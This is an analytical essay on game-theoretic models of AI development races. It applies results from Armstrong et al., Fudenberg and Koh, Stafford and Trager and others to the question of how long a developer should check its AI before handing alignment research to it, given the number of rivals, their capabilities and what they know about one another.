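Two strong, evenly matched teams are nearly safe as long as neither knows how close the other is. Once they find out, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.1. In the lopsided race, by contrast, the leader takes needless risks if it cannot see how weak its rival is.

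When capability matters a great deal, close races are a larger problem than weak teams. If each team knows only its own capability, a team wins with low safety only when every team is weak, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ^n. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from two teams being close together, which is more likely because its probability shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent if capabilities are private and 9.7 percent if they are public.

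This also hurts the teams. In the example with μ = 2, each team's average payoff falls from 0.50 with no information to 0.33 with private information and 0.29 with public information. The teams would be better off if none of them could get this information, but a team that has it gains by acting on it.

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when e and μ are both low, where public information can be safer than private information. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 50 percent if teams know nothing, 78 percent if each knows only its own capability (private information), and 67 percent if each knows both teams' capabilities (public information). A runner-up with low enmity is willing to let a safer leader win, but only if it knows there is one. By the formulas in the table, the exception holds for any enmity below 1 whenever μ is no larger than e, and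 at e = 0.5 it holds until μ reaches about 1.7. Knowing nothing is still safest, although the comparison between private and public information changes again in later models that add luck.

### Reading safety as time spent waiting

To turn this into a model of handoff, suppose that the first developer to hand off wins, and that checking an AI until it is completely safe takes 12 months, with each month removing an equal amount of risk. A developer that spends six months checking has s = 0.5, and 1 − s is its residual misalignment risk. Capability, c, becomes the developer's head start, which is how much earlier than others it has an AI capable enough for handoff, also in units of 12 months. The developer with the highest c − s hands off first.

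When information is public, a developer whose lead over its nearest rival is L months should wait L/e months, up to 12, before handing off. At e = 1, it hands off on the day its rival becomes able to, which with a three-month lead means a 75 percent risk. At e = 0.5, the same lead lets it wait six months, until the risk is 50 percent. The rival, which has a capable AI from month three, could hand off just before then at a 75 percent risk, but its expected payoff would be 0.25, no better than if it let the leader go first.

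This approach suits a lead of known length, for which a constant rival hazard works badly. It also removes two of the guesses in the earlier calculation. The rival's hand-off date is now its own best choice, and the second-place value w is (1 − e) times the probability that the rival succeeds. For example, the earlier w of 0.3 fits an enmity e of 0.5 and a rival that hands off at a 40 percent risk of failure.

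A developer that knows only its own position waits for a fixed fraction of its head start, which is the time between when it becomes capable and the latest date at which anyone might. With two developers and e = 1, the fraction is one half. The developers that become capable last therefore check the least, as latecomers may also do in the race between researchers.

A developer about to hand off knows when its own AI became capable, so the no-information case applies instead to a policy that developers adopt years earlier, before they can tell who will lead. In the example with μ = 2, two developers choosing at that earlier stage would both plan to be completely safe. If they later turned out to be close together in the race, each would want to abandon that plan.

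### Checking that takes more than a straight line

When Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) published the model in *AI and Society*, they made its practical lessons conditional on the results persisting in "more realistic models and analysis". For handoff, the easiest assumption to test is how much speed a team gives up for safety. The one-for-one trade between the two is only a matter of units, since another rate would be the same as a different μ. But the model also assumes that every step toward safety slows a team by the same amount, and it starts from an AI that is certain to fail. Neither holds in the earlier calculation, where the risk began at 40 percent and fell by a constant proportion.

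With that curve, a safety learning rate of 0.2 a month and a three-month lead, the rival can hand off as soon as its AI becomes capable, with a 60 percent chance of success. If e is 0.5, the leader's success is worth at most 0.5 to the rival, so the rival will not hold back. The leader therefore has to hand off by month three, at a 22 percent risk, whereas with the straight line it could wait until month six. The leader can wait beyond month three only if e is below about 0.23. Even at e = 0.2, it gains just two and a half weeks, compared with the full 12 months under the straight line.

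So the leader can still wait for about as long as its lead, but low enmity no longer multiplies that time. If the AI is almost certainly misaligned at the start, low enmity again lengthens the wait, though by less. With an initial risk of 100 percent and e = 0.5, the leader could wait 4.9 months. A developer should be wary of relying on a rival's goodwill for extra time unless handing off without checks would be close to suicidal for the rival too.

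Safety work might also speed a developer up, which the model rules out. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide computing power between safety and performance, and allows the trade-off between the two to be steep, absent or even reversed. It gives the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe as well as capable. If safety slowed developers down half as much in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader facing the same gap could have twice as much safety, up to the maximum.

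That possibility carries over to handoff only in part. Waiting always causes some delay, but a developer can test its AI while still building it and so begin the wait with a lower risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who oppose racing, set out an argument that points the other way in *Against racing to AGI*. If alignment research depends on ever more advanced systems to study and work with, a developer that stops advancing its AI while it checks will learn more slowly than the straight line or the curve implies.

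The model also leaves out which AI the developer hands off to. If a breakthrough halves the time that complete safety takes, a leader with public information waits as long as before and gets twice the safety, up to the maximum. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model, explains that companies that know how to make their systems safer may instead deploy more capable and riskier ones, until the danger returns to its original level. The safety gain is secure only if the companies are already near the limit of the performance they can reach. A developer with better tests could similarly hand off to a stronger AI, or hand off more of its decisions, and end up with the same residual risk as before.

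### Playing once, without reacting

Teams in the model choose only once, which matters less on its own than it seems. A plan to hand off in month six takes effect only if no rival has handed off by then, so a developer that reaches month six and sees that nobody has gone first has learned nothing its plan didn't already account for. It would have reason to revise the plan if it learned of a rival's progress, or if its own restraint could change what the rival did.

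Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study this kind of restraint. They class *Racing to the Precipice* as a static model, in which firms decide once. In their own model, two firms choose their speed at every moment and can see each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a shared disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. In one equilibrium, both firms always race. In another, a leader advances a chosen distance beyond the safe limit, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Firms that are level pause together if they are not too far beyond that limit. Only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, both patterns are equilibria when it is intermediate, and only pausing is an equilibrium when it is high.

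Two equal teams do far worse in *Racing to the Precipice* than in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With public information, they choose zero safety at any positive level of enmity, because the smallest cut in safety wins the whole race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a slight lead brings only slightly higher profits, and the rival has time to respond. A handoff seems closer to the winner-take-all case if the AI that takes over soon becomes impossible to catch, since the rival would then respond too late. Before either developer hands off, they can still watch and respond to each other, so a pause between equals is more plausible than *Racing to the Precipice* implies.

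Whether rivals can make small cuts to safety also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives two states only two options, pausing with complete safety or racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Its formulas imply that, if the states are evenly matched and get nothing from coming second, each will pause when the other does, provided a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. For a state to pause when the other races, a catastrophe must be at least 8.9 times as bad. Between those two values, pausing together and racing together are both stable.

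Those limits correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10 on Armstrong and colleagues' scale, and at both levels two equal teams with public information would still take no precautions. Part of the contrast arises because Roussel and colleagues include luck. The rest arises because their model has no middle option, so neither state can undercut the other by a little. Developers, by contrast, can easily make small undercuts by bringing a handoff date forward a day at a time.

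### Uncertain winners and dangerous losers

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call this a strong assumption and use a formula in which a higher score only makes winning more likely. The size of this effect depends on what they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 wins the race 73 percent of the time when decisiveness is 10 and 52 percent of the time when it is 1. If teams do not know their capabilities, they act more safely when luck matters more, because skipping precautions then improves their chances less. The first developer to hand off could likewise fail to win, for example because a rival hands off later to a much better AI.

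A trailing rival may also take risks in the hope of getting lucky. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that decide in each period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better, which is close to choosing a handoff date. Their knowledge grows partly by chance, so the trailing state may catch up. If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state has little hope of winning, a closer race is more dangerous, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. But if enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it cuts corners to get ahead, and the shared risk falls when it draws level. A leader facing such a rival cannot assume that a longer lead makes everyone safer.

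When the model is applied to handoff, its most doubtful assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption but acknowledge that a state that has lost might still build its own system. Jensen and colleagues compare this assumption with one in which every developer has an independent chance of causing a disaster. They find that when the risks are independent and safety reduces performance only slightly, helping the more productive developer is worse for safety than helping its competitor, because the wider gap leads the less capable developer to take fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, since each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit.

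In the handoff example with the 40 percent initial risk, the leader hands off after three months at a risk of 22 percent, and its rival is ready to hand off the same day at a risk of 40 percent. If the rival goes ahead and the two risks are independent, the chance that both handoffs succeed is 47 percent, compared with 78 percent if only the leader hands off. A developer that plans to use its whole lead for checking needs some reason to believe that its rival will hold back after losing the race, or that its own AI could stop the rival in time.

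## How the number and closeness of rivals move the date

More rivals can shorten a developer's wait before handing alignment research to AI in three ways. Any rival might overtake the developer, so each one adds to the risk of being overtaken. The strongest rival is also likely to be closer behind. And each developer is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI less safe. Which of these matters most depends on whether the developer knows where it stands in the race.

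### Adding up the hazards

In the constant-hazard calculation, a single rival had a 5 percent chance of arriving each month. If k such rivals work independently, the combined hazard is k times as large. The other inputs and the threshold formula, m* = (1 − w)H/(H + σ), stay the same.

| Rivals | Combined hazard per month | Risk at handoff | Wait | Value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 5.2 months | 0.73 |
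| 2 | 10% | 23% | 2.7 months | 0.66 |
| 3 | 15% | 30% | 1.4 months | 0.62 |
| 4 | 20% | 35% | 0.7 months | 0.61 |
| 6 | 30% | 40% | none | 0.60 |

The second rival shortens checking the most, by two and a half months. With four rivals, the best plan is worth barely more than handing off at once. Immediate handoff becomes the best choice when the rivals' combined hazard reaches σm0/(1 − w − m0), or about 27 percent a month, which takes six rivals.

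The table keeps w at 0.3, although rivals with more competitors will probably check their own AI less, which makes losing to them worse. If we allow for this by setting enmity to 0.5 and assuming that every developer hands off at the same threshold, the wait is 6.4 months with one rival, 3.5 with two, 0.9 with four and still zero with six. These waits are a little longer than the table's because w was set for a rival that hands off at a 40 percent risk, and most of these rivals are more careful.

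### Rivals that depend on the same events

Adding the rivals' hazards together overstates the pressure when rivals advance for the same reasons. A published discovery helps all of them, and a leak of the leader's methods may too. Several rivals might then overtake the developer in the same week, but in this calculation that is no worse than being overtaken by one.

Suppose half of each rival's 5 percent monthly hazard comes from events that would bring all the rivals at once. Four rivals then have a combined hazard of 2.5 + 4 × 2.5, or 12.5 percent a month, instead of 20. The developer can wait 2.0 months instead of 0.7. With six rivals it can wait one month, whereas if the hazards were simply added it would have to hand off immediately. If the whole hazard came from shared events, any number of rivals would have the same combined hazard as one.

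If the shared events are all leaks, better security would remove that part of the hazard. This would lengthen the wait from 5.2 to 8.2 months with one rival, but only from 2.0 to 2.7 months with four, because with four most of the hazard comes from the rivals' own work.

Developers that build on the same methods may share the same flaws. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can each deploy an AI now, or test it and decide later. Deploying first brings a larger market share, but this matters only if the rival's AI is also safe, since an unsafe rival would not be competing for the market later. When the two AIs are more alike, a safe one is more likely to face a safe competitor, so the firms are more tempted to deploy early.

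Similarity can also make firms wait. If one firm's deployment reveals whether both AIs are safe, each would like the other to go first. But Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe AI after one period. A developer might learn this way from a rival's partial handoff, but it might not survive a rival's catastrophic full handoff.

### The gap between first and second

In the racing-to-the-precipice model, the teams' capabilities are n random points between 0 and μ. These points divide the range into n + 1 pieces, including the one below the weakest team and the one above the strongest. By symmetry, each piece has an average length of μ/(n + 1). The gap between the top two teams is one of these pieces, so it averages μ/3 with two teams and μ/6 with five.

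If we read complete safety as needing 12 months of checking and set μ to 2, the developers' head starts vary by up to 24 months. With two developers, the leader is eight months ahead on average. Its average lead falls to four months with five developers and to just over two months with ten. If capabilities are public and enmity is at its maximum, the probability of disaster rises from 42 percent with two developers to 67 percent with five and 82 percent with ten.

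These are averages over all possible races. Once the positions are public, a newcomer that starts behind the runner-up does not affect the leader's wait. The chance that a newcomer lands in the top two falls from two in three for the third developer to join to one in five for the tenth. A developer that knows where its rivals stand should therefore pay more attention to its lead, L, than to their number.

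### When extra rivals do not shorten the wait

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams makes the race safer in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

| Capability spread, μ | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.8 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
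| 10 | 0.75% | 0.04% |

In this version of the model, a team takes risks only if its capability is below en − e + 1. That limit is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five, so more of the teams take risks in a larger race. But the most capable team wins, and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two. When μ is 5, the winner falls below the limit in (1.5/5)² of races with two teams, or 9 percent, and in (3/5)⁵ of races with five, or 8 percent. In those races, the best of five also tends to be proportionally closer to the limit, so its risk averages one sixth instead of one third. The average risk across all races is therefore 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

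The exception is of little practical use. Five teams become safer than two only once μ passes about 3.8, when the risk is down to 5 percent for both. At maximum enmity, the threshold is 7.3. In the handoff reading, a μ of 3.8 means that head starts vary by almost four years. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They think splitting teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could somehow be kept from recalling each other's capabilities.

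Economists have found another exception in games where firms choose when to enter a market. Entry becomes cheaper over time, but each firm that enters lowers the others' profits. *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2013) shows that, in one standard version of this game, having more than two competitors does not make the first entry happen earlier.

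*Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) describes a mechanism that weakens the incentive to go first. Suppose there are three firms, and coming second is much more profitable than coming third. The firms race for second place, so the second entry happens early. A firm that wanted the market to itself for a while would have to enter even earlier, at a higher cost. If a monopoly is not much more profitable than sharing the market with one competitor, entering earlier is not worth the extra cost, and the first two firms enter together.

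Something similar could happen in a race to release AI products, where latecomers still find customers. It could happen with handoffs only if second place were also worth competing for. If the first successful handoff settles the contest, rivals have no reason to compete for second place, so competition for first place doesn't ease in this way.

### A smaller chance of winning

The precipice model shows the effect of a lower chance of winning most clearly when no team knows any team's capability. Each team's safety level is then μ/(en), which is inversely proportional to the number of teams, n. At maximum enmity (e = 1) and a μ of 2, two teams choose complete safety, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and cause a disaster 60 percent of the time.

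*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar result with teams that copy whatever has worked for others. Each team needs a fixed number of steps to reach a large prize. A team that ignores safety moves s times as fast, but loses everything with probability p. When the prize is close, the teams do better if all of them are safe than if all ignore safety, provided p is above 1 − 1/s. This condition is the same for any number of teams.

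Whether teams learn to be safe does depend on their number. A safe team gets part of the prize only if all N teams are safe, and its share is then 1/N. An unsafe team shares the prize only with other unsafe teams, so it gets all of it, half of it, a third and so on down to 1/N, depending on how many there are. It also collects its winnings s times as fast. Adding up these cases, imitation favors safety only if

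1/N > (1 − p) · s · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, p has to exceed 78 percent for two teams to choose safety, and 94 percent for five. All the teams would be better off safe once p exceeds 33 percent. Between 33 percent and the higher threshold, they end up racing unsafely to their own detriment, and this range is wider with more teams.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, object that this kind of model leaves out strategic choice and relies on natural selection to eliminate unsafe developers. A few companies deciding once whether to hand off will have few earlier races to learn from. But more rivals make safety harder to sustain even when players calculate instead of imitating each other. With the same payoffs, safety can be a Nash equilibrium only if p is above 1 − 1/(Ns), which is 67 percent with two teams and 87 percent with five.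 A single unsafe team can take the whole prize from all the safe ones, which is more tempting when staying safe yields a fifth of the prize instead of half.

Real developers also do not all compete equally with one another. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same race on networks of 100 or more players. Letting each player compete only with its four neighbors on a grid changed very little. When a few players had many connections and most had few, unsafe behavior became less common under almost all conditions. Such a network may describe a whole industry, but it probably does not describe a handful of leading companies that all watch each other.

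### Splitting up an industry

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more of them go to speed and less to safety. Artificial general intelligence then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Gan similarly finds that each lab races harder as the number of labs grows.

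The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of reaching artificial general intelligence turns from positive to negative for the firm that reaches it. The firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

The handoff calculation can produce the same behavior. Suppose a developer assigns a value of 0.64 to a world in which nobody ever hands off. Its best plan is worth 0.73 with one rival and 0.66 with two. With three rivals, the best plan is worth 0.62, so the developer would prefer that nobody handed off. It still hands off after 1.4 months, because the only alternative within its control is to be overtaken, which is worth 0.3. A developer in this position could sincerely campaign for a common rule against handoffs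 while preparing its own handoff.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make firms safer when there are few of them, because each then has enough for both speed and safety. The researchers therefore see a case for limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. It also helps if a firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, since its rivals should then slow down too.

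Like Gan's finding, these results apply to handoff dates only if firms gain speed by checking less. Another limitation is that they assume the industry's total resources are fixed. A merger between two AI companies fits this assumption well, since the combined company has the chips and staff of both, but a newcomer that brings its own money and chips fits it less well, because it adds to the total.

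### Leaders, laggards and luck

Stafford and colleagues let developers' positions in the race change, whereas the models so far have treated them as fixed or unknown. Two states each have a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and each has the same chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can wait or use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build. At level 2 it can also use a weaker version, which is less likely to win but also less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the danger is gone. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by e. In a handoff, using the weaker version might mean handing off fewer decisions, or handing off to a less capable AI.

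Suppose both states are at level 2. If they wait for level 3, each will lose the race half the time, for an average loss of e/2. If one tries the weaker version now, it has a 50 percent chance of ending the race, including a 5 percent chance of disaster. Trying now would reduce its average loss from losing the race by 0.5 × e/2 but add 0.05 from the risk of disaster, so it will hold back only if e is no more than 0.2.

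With four equal states, each would lose three times out of four if it waited, and the limit on enmity drops to 0.13. Stafford and colleagues did not make this calculation, but they expect more competitors to lower the limit, because each is less likely to win safely.

A laggard at level 1 has only one version of the technology and does not understand it well. Catching up therefore makes a capable laggard with high enmity less dangerous, because it can then get the same performance more safely. While the laggard is behind, the leader sometimes takes more risk too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In a handoff race, the laggard may hand off early because it expects to lose otherwise, which leaves the leader less time than its lead suggests.

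Making the most powerful version safer can make a disaster more likely, because the states become more willing to use it. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can be willing to wait. Above 20 percent, the leader can be willing to wait as well, and if the states draw level they use only the weaker version. Reducing the danger from 21 to 16 percent would therefore increase the overall chance of a disaster. With higher enmity, the danger has to be greater before the states hold back.

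A partial improvement in alignment methods could have the same effect on handoff if it persuaded a trailing developer to hand off instead of waiting. Improvements reliably help only if developers would hand off at the first opportunity anyway, or if the improvements remove nearly all of the danger.

Adding a third state gives similar results. When enmity is low, or a laggard's technology is unlikely to win, one leader and two laggards is the safest arrangement. When enmity is high and a laggard's technology is likely to win, a three-way tie is safest. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

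### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out

A leader may be able to reduce the number of its rivals by making a deal. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard stops pursuing the most powerful technology. They compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries with civilian nuclear energy if those countries do not build weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have done so, although alliances and other factors also helped keep the number low.

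Paying the laggard to stay out of the race works less well than sharing discoveries with it. If the leader pays in installments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and the laggard knows this from the start. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal, so the leader has a continuing reason to honor it. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

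When winning is very valuable, the leader and the laggard can reach a deal only if the gap between them is moderate. If the gap is too large, the laggard isn't enough of a threat to make the leader share anything, and if it is too small, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to drop out.

In the handoff calculation, persuading one of two equal rivals to drop out would lengthen the wait from 2.7 to 5.2 months. The actual gain would be smaller, because the deal works by keeping the laggard able to come back. If the deal collapsed, the leader would face a stronger rival than before. The leader could limit this danger by sharing methods for checking AI rather than methods for making AI more capable, though Stafford and Trager do not model safety work separately.

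### Which rivals to count

A developer deciding when to hand off should count the rivals that could overtake it before its planned date. But that date depends on which rivals it counts, so the developer can first set a date based on the nearest rival, then check whether any others could overtake it before then.

Suppose one rival could arrive at any time, with the usual hazard of 5 percent a month. Three others will not have a capable AI before month three, after which each has the same hazard. The developer should wait until the risk falls to 14 percent if one rival is active, but only to 35 percent if four are. By month three the risk is 22 percent, which is worth reducing further with one active rival but not with four, so the developer should hand off just as the other three become active. If they needed six months instead of three, the developer would hand off after 5.2 months, as it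 would with only one rival.

Counting all four rivals from the first day would lead the developer to hand off after 0.7 months, at a 35 percent risk. This would lower its plan's value from 0.71 to 0.64, a larger loss than most of the errors in the other inputs would cause. Companies that would advance only because of the same leak or discovery should count as little more than one rival.

The number of rivals can also change while a developer waits. A developer that shows how valuable a handoff could be may attract more competitors, as the most promising projects did in Hill and Stein's study.

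Rivals that are too slow to affect the date can still affect what happens afterwards, if the first handoff does not stop them from making their own. In the example, the developer hands off in month three with a 78 percent chance of success. If all four rivals later hand off at a 40 percent risk, and the risks are independent, the chance that every handoff succeeds is 10 percent. If the AIs are so similar that they tend to fail for the same reason, the chance could be as high as 60 percent. A developer can leave these slower rivals out when it calculates how long to wait, but it will need a way to deal with them after the handoff.

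## What developers know about one another

A developer deciding when to hand alignment research to AI may know how capable a rival's AI is, whether the rival has paused to check it, and whether the rival would be willing to pause. The racing-to-the-precipice model covers only knowledge of capability, and in that model, more of this knowledge usually makes a disaster more likely. Knowing that a rival has paused, or would pause, can make a disaster less likely.

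### How capable a rival is

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, luck also affects who wins, and this changes which information is dangerous. Luck matters less when decisiveness, m, is higher.

Even when luck plays a part in the race, two states that know nothing about capabilities, not even their own, are always at least as safe as two that know only their own. If each state also knows its rival's capabilities, lopsided races become safer and close ones more dangerous.

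In the model without luck, a lopsided race can become much safer when the states know each other's capabilities. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the capabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. If each state knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the laggard 0.07. If each also knows the other's, the leader chooses complete safety and the laggard chooses 0.5, because the laggard would rather let a careful leader win than win with a dangerous system of its own.

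Luck makes close races less dangerous. Suppose two states know that they are exactly level, and one cuts its safety s by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and each extra win gains it es. In return, it bears ε more risk in the half of the races it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost are equal when

mes/4 = 1/2, so s = 2/(me)

up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, level states choose a safety of 0.22 when m is 10 and 0.44 when m is 5. They choose complete safety once m falls to about 2.2. Without luck, they would take no precautions at all.

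When capabilities are private, the danger falls more slowly as luck matters more. The winner and the loser are usually some distance apart in capability, so a little luck hardly changes either state's chances. Public information is therefore safer than private information when luck matters a lot, and more dangerous when it matters little. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a capability spread, μ, of 1.44, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6.

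The penalty for public information depends on the spread. For the values in that example, the formulas without luck give a risk of about 49 percent whether information is public or private, so the penalty almost disappears in the most decisive races. The penalty is much larger when the spread is wide, as in the earlier example with a spread of 10.

A laggard also has no reason to give up unless it prefers a rival's success to a disaster. At maximum enmity, it has no such preference. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest this is why North Korea pursued nuclear weapons when most countries with little chance of catching up did not.

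They match the model to four historical cases.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | South African nuclear weapons: low risk | Intercontinental missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
| **Public capabilities** | Space Race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

South Africa built its nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match them. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which had been in no hurry, launched its own four months later. Also in October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American officials could not check this, believed they were behind, and rushed to build missiles. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to the United States' 40.

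These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and most show how fast a country built something rather than how carefully. The missile case also fits less well after 1961, because the United States knew by then that it was far ahead, yet it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Einstein wrote that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one, but the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become clear. A developer that learns its rivals are far behind might therefore not use the extra time to check its AI.

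Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the work would take, and it spent more on speed and less on safety. If AI follows the same course, developers could learn each other's positions fairly safely while a handoff is years away. That knowledge would be more dangerous once they can all roughly predict when handoff will be possible and expect the first handoff to settle the race.

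### Whether a rival has paused

A rival can respond to a pause. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both have stopped, the firms face a hazard λ(t) of a shared disaster, where t is the leader's technology.

Let G(t, u) be the proportional rate at which a firm's profit grows as its own technology passes t, when its rival's technology is at u. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the leading technology ends up between two limits:

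- the floor is the first t at which G(t, 0) ≤ λ(t);
- the ceiling is the first t at which G(t, t) ≤ λ(t).

The floor is where a monopolist, a firm whose rival never started, would stop. The ceiling is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and kept believing, wrongly, that the rival was about to stop. It expects each further step to put it ahead, but the rival keeps pace, so it always overestimates the profit from continuing. It stops only when even the overestimated profit no longer justifies the risk.

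To see why neither firm goes past the ceiling, suppose both have reached it and one stops. The other sees that its rival has stopped, so it has no reason to continue either. Each firm can therefore get both to stop by stopping first. Continuing could at best bring what the overoptimistic firm hopes for, which at this point is worth less than stopping. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms. If only one firm were still advancing, it would stop. If two were, each would know that the other would follow if it stopped, and the same reasoning extends to any larger number.

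The floor depends on the assumption that a firm's own progress is at least as valuable, proportionally, when its rival is more advanced. The last firm to stop has a rival at least as advanced as the monopolist's, so it gains at least as much from continuing and will go at least as far. The two firms could not stop together before the floor, because either would do better to wait a moment, see the other stop, and continue alone.

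Perfect observation rules out an endless race, but the firms may still stop very late. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for shares of a growing prize. If their unit of time is a year, the hazard starts at 20 percent a year and rises exponentially at a rate of 40 percent a year. The floor is at 1.9 years and the ceiling at 3.5, and in the equilibrium they calculate, both firms stop at the ceiling. The chance that the disaster has happened by then is 78 percent, compared with 44 percent at the floor. If leading did not increase a firm's share, both would stop after one year, with a 22 percent chance of disaster.

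### When news of a pause travels slowly

Suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until it finds out, it keeps advancing, so the rival falls behind and the disaster can still happen. If the delays are long enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race forever, although there are still other equilibria in which they stop.

Fudenberg and Koh work out how slow it has to be in a simpler case. Each year of a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, each year of its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β, and firms discount future profits at a rate r. The hazard λ is constant and larger than α, so the firms would like to stop together at once. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the news arrives at a rate below

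rα / (λ − α + β)

The example sets α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.1 and λ = 1, so the disaster comes after a year on average. For each dollar of current yearly profit, stopping together is worth $10.00, racing forever is worth $1.18, and stopping alone is worth $0.74 if the rival never responds. A firm that stops first therefore risks 44 cents to gain almost nine dollars, and even a small chance that its rival responds in time makes stopping worthwhile. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to reach the rival. With these payoffs, two firms that trust each other need very little monitoring.

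Some delay remains even when news travels faster. Each firm would rather stop second, because it earns a little more while news of its rival's stop is on its way. But this gain shrinks as news gets faster, while continuing together does both firms great harm, so neither waits long to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms exceed the ceiling by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay, as long as news is fast enough and the pressure from a racing rival does not fade.

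### Whether a rival would ever pause

In those calculations, each firm knows that its rival is rational and will stop if it sees the firm stop. Now suppose the rival might be a type that never stops. Let p be the probability that the rival is rational, which is the firm's trust in it. The firms can now try to stop in two ways.

One firm can stop first and hope the other follows, which is more attractive when trust is high and news travels fast. Or both can stop on a date they both expect, without waiting for each other. This takes less trust when news is slow, but each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival stopped. Waiting keeps the firm from falling behind alone if the rival never stops, but if the rival did stop, the disaster may happen before the confirmation arrives.

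Faster detection makes this kind of waiting cheaper. In the same example, if confirmation takes 2.3 years on average, a firm that waits for it gets $5.20 instead of $10.00 when its rival has stopped. If confirmation takes 6.7 months, it gets $7.90. More firms will then choose to wait, and if both wait, neither stops. With p at 8.3 percent, better monitoring first does harm and then helps:

| Average delay before detection | Equilibria |
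|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Rational firms stop together, or everyone races forever |
| 6.7 months to 2.3 years | Everyone races forever |
| Less than 6.7 months | Rational firms can stop at once, and endless racing is no longer certain |

The rows of the table correspond to three zones of trust. When trust is low, firms race until the disaster happens in every equilibrium. When it is intermediate, stopping together is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever, because no firm is willing to stop first. When it is high, a firm would stop first if it thought its rival was likely to hold out, which limits the probability that two rational firms race forever. If the odds that a rival is rational are k times the odds needed for a firm to stop first, that probability is at most 1/k². Better monitoring changes the boundaries between the zones, so the same 8.3 percent trust is intermediate when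 detection is slow, low when it is faster, and high when it is faster still.

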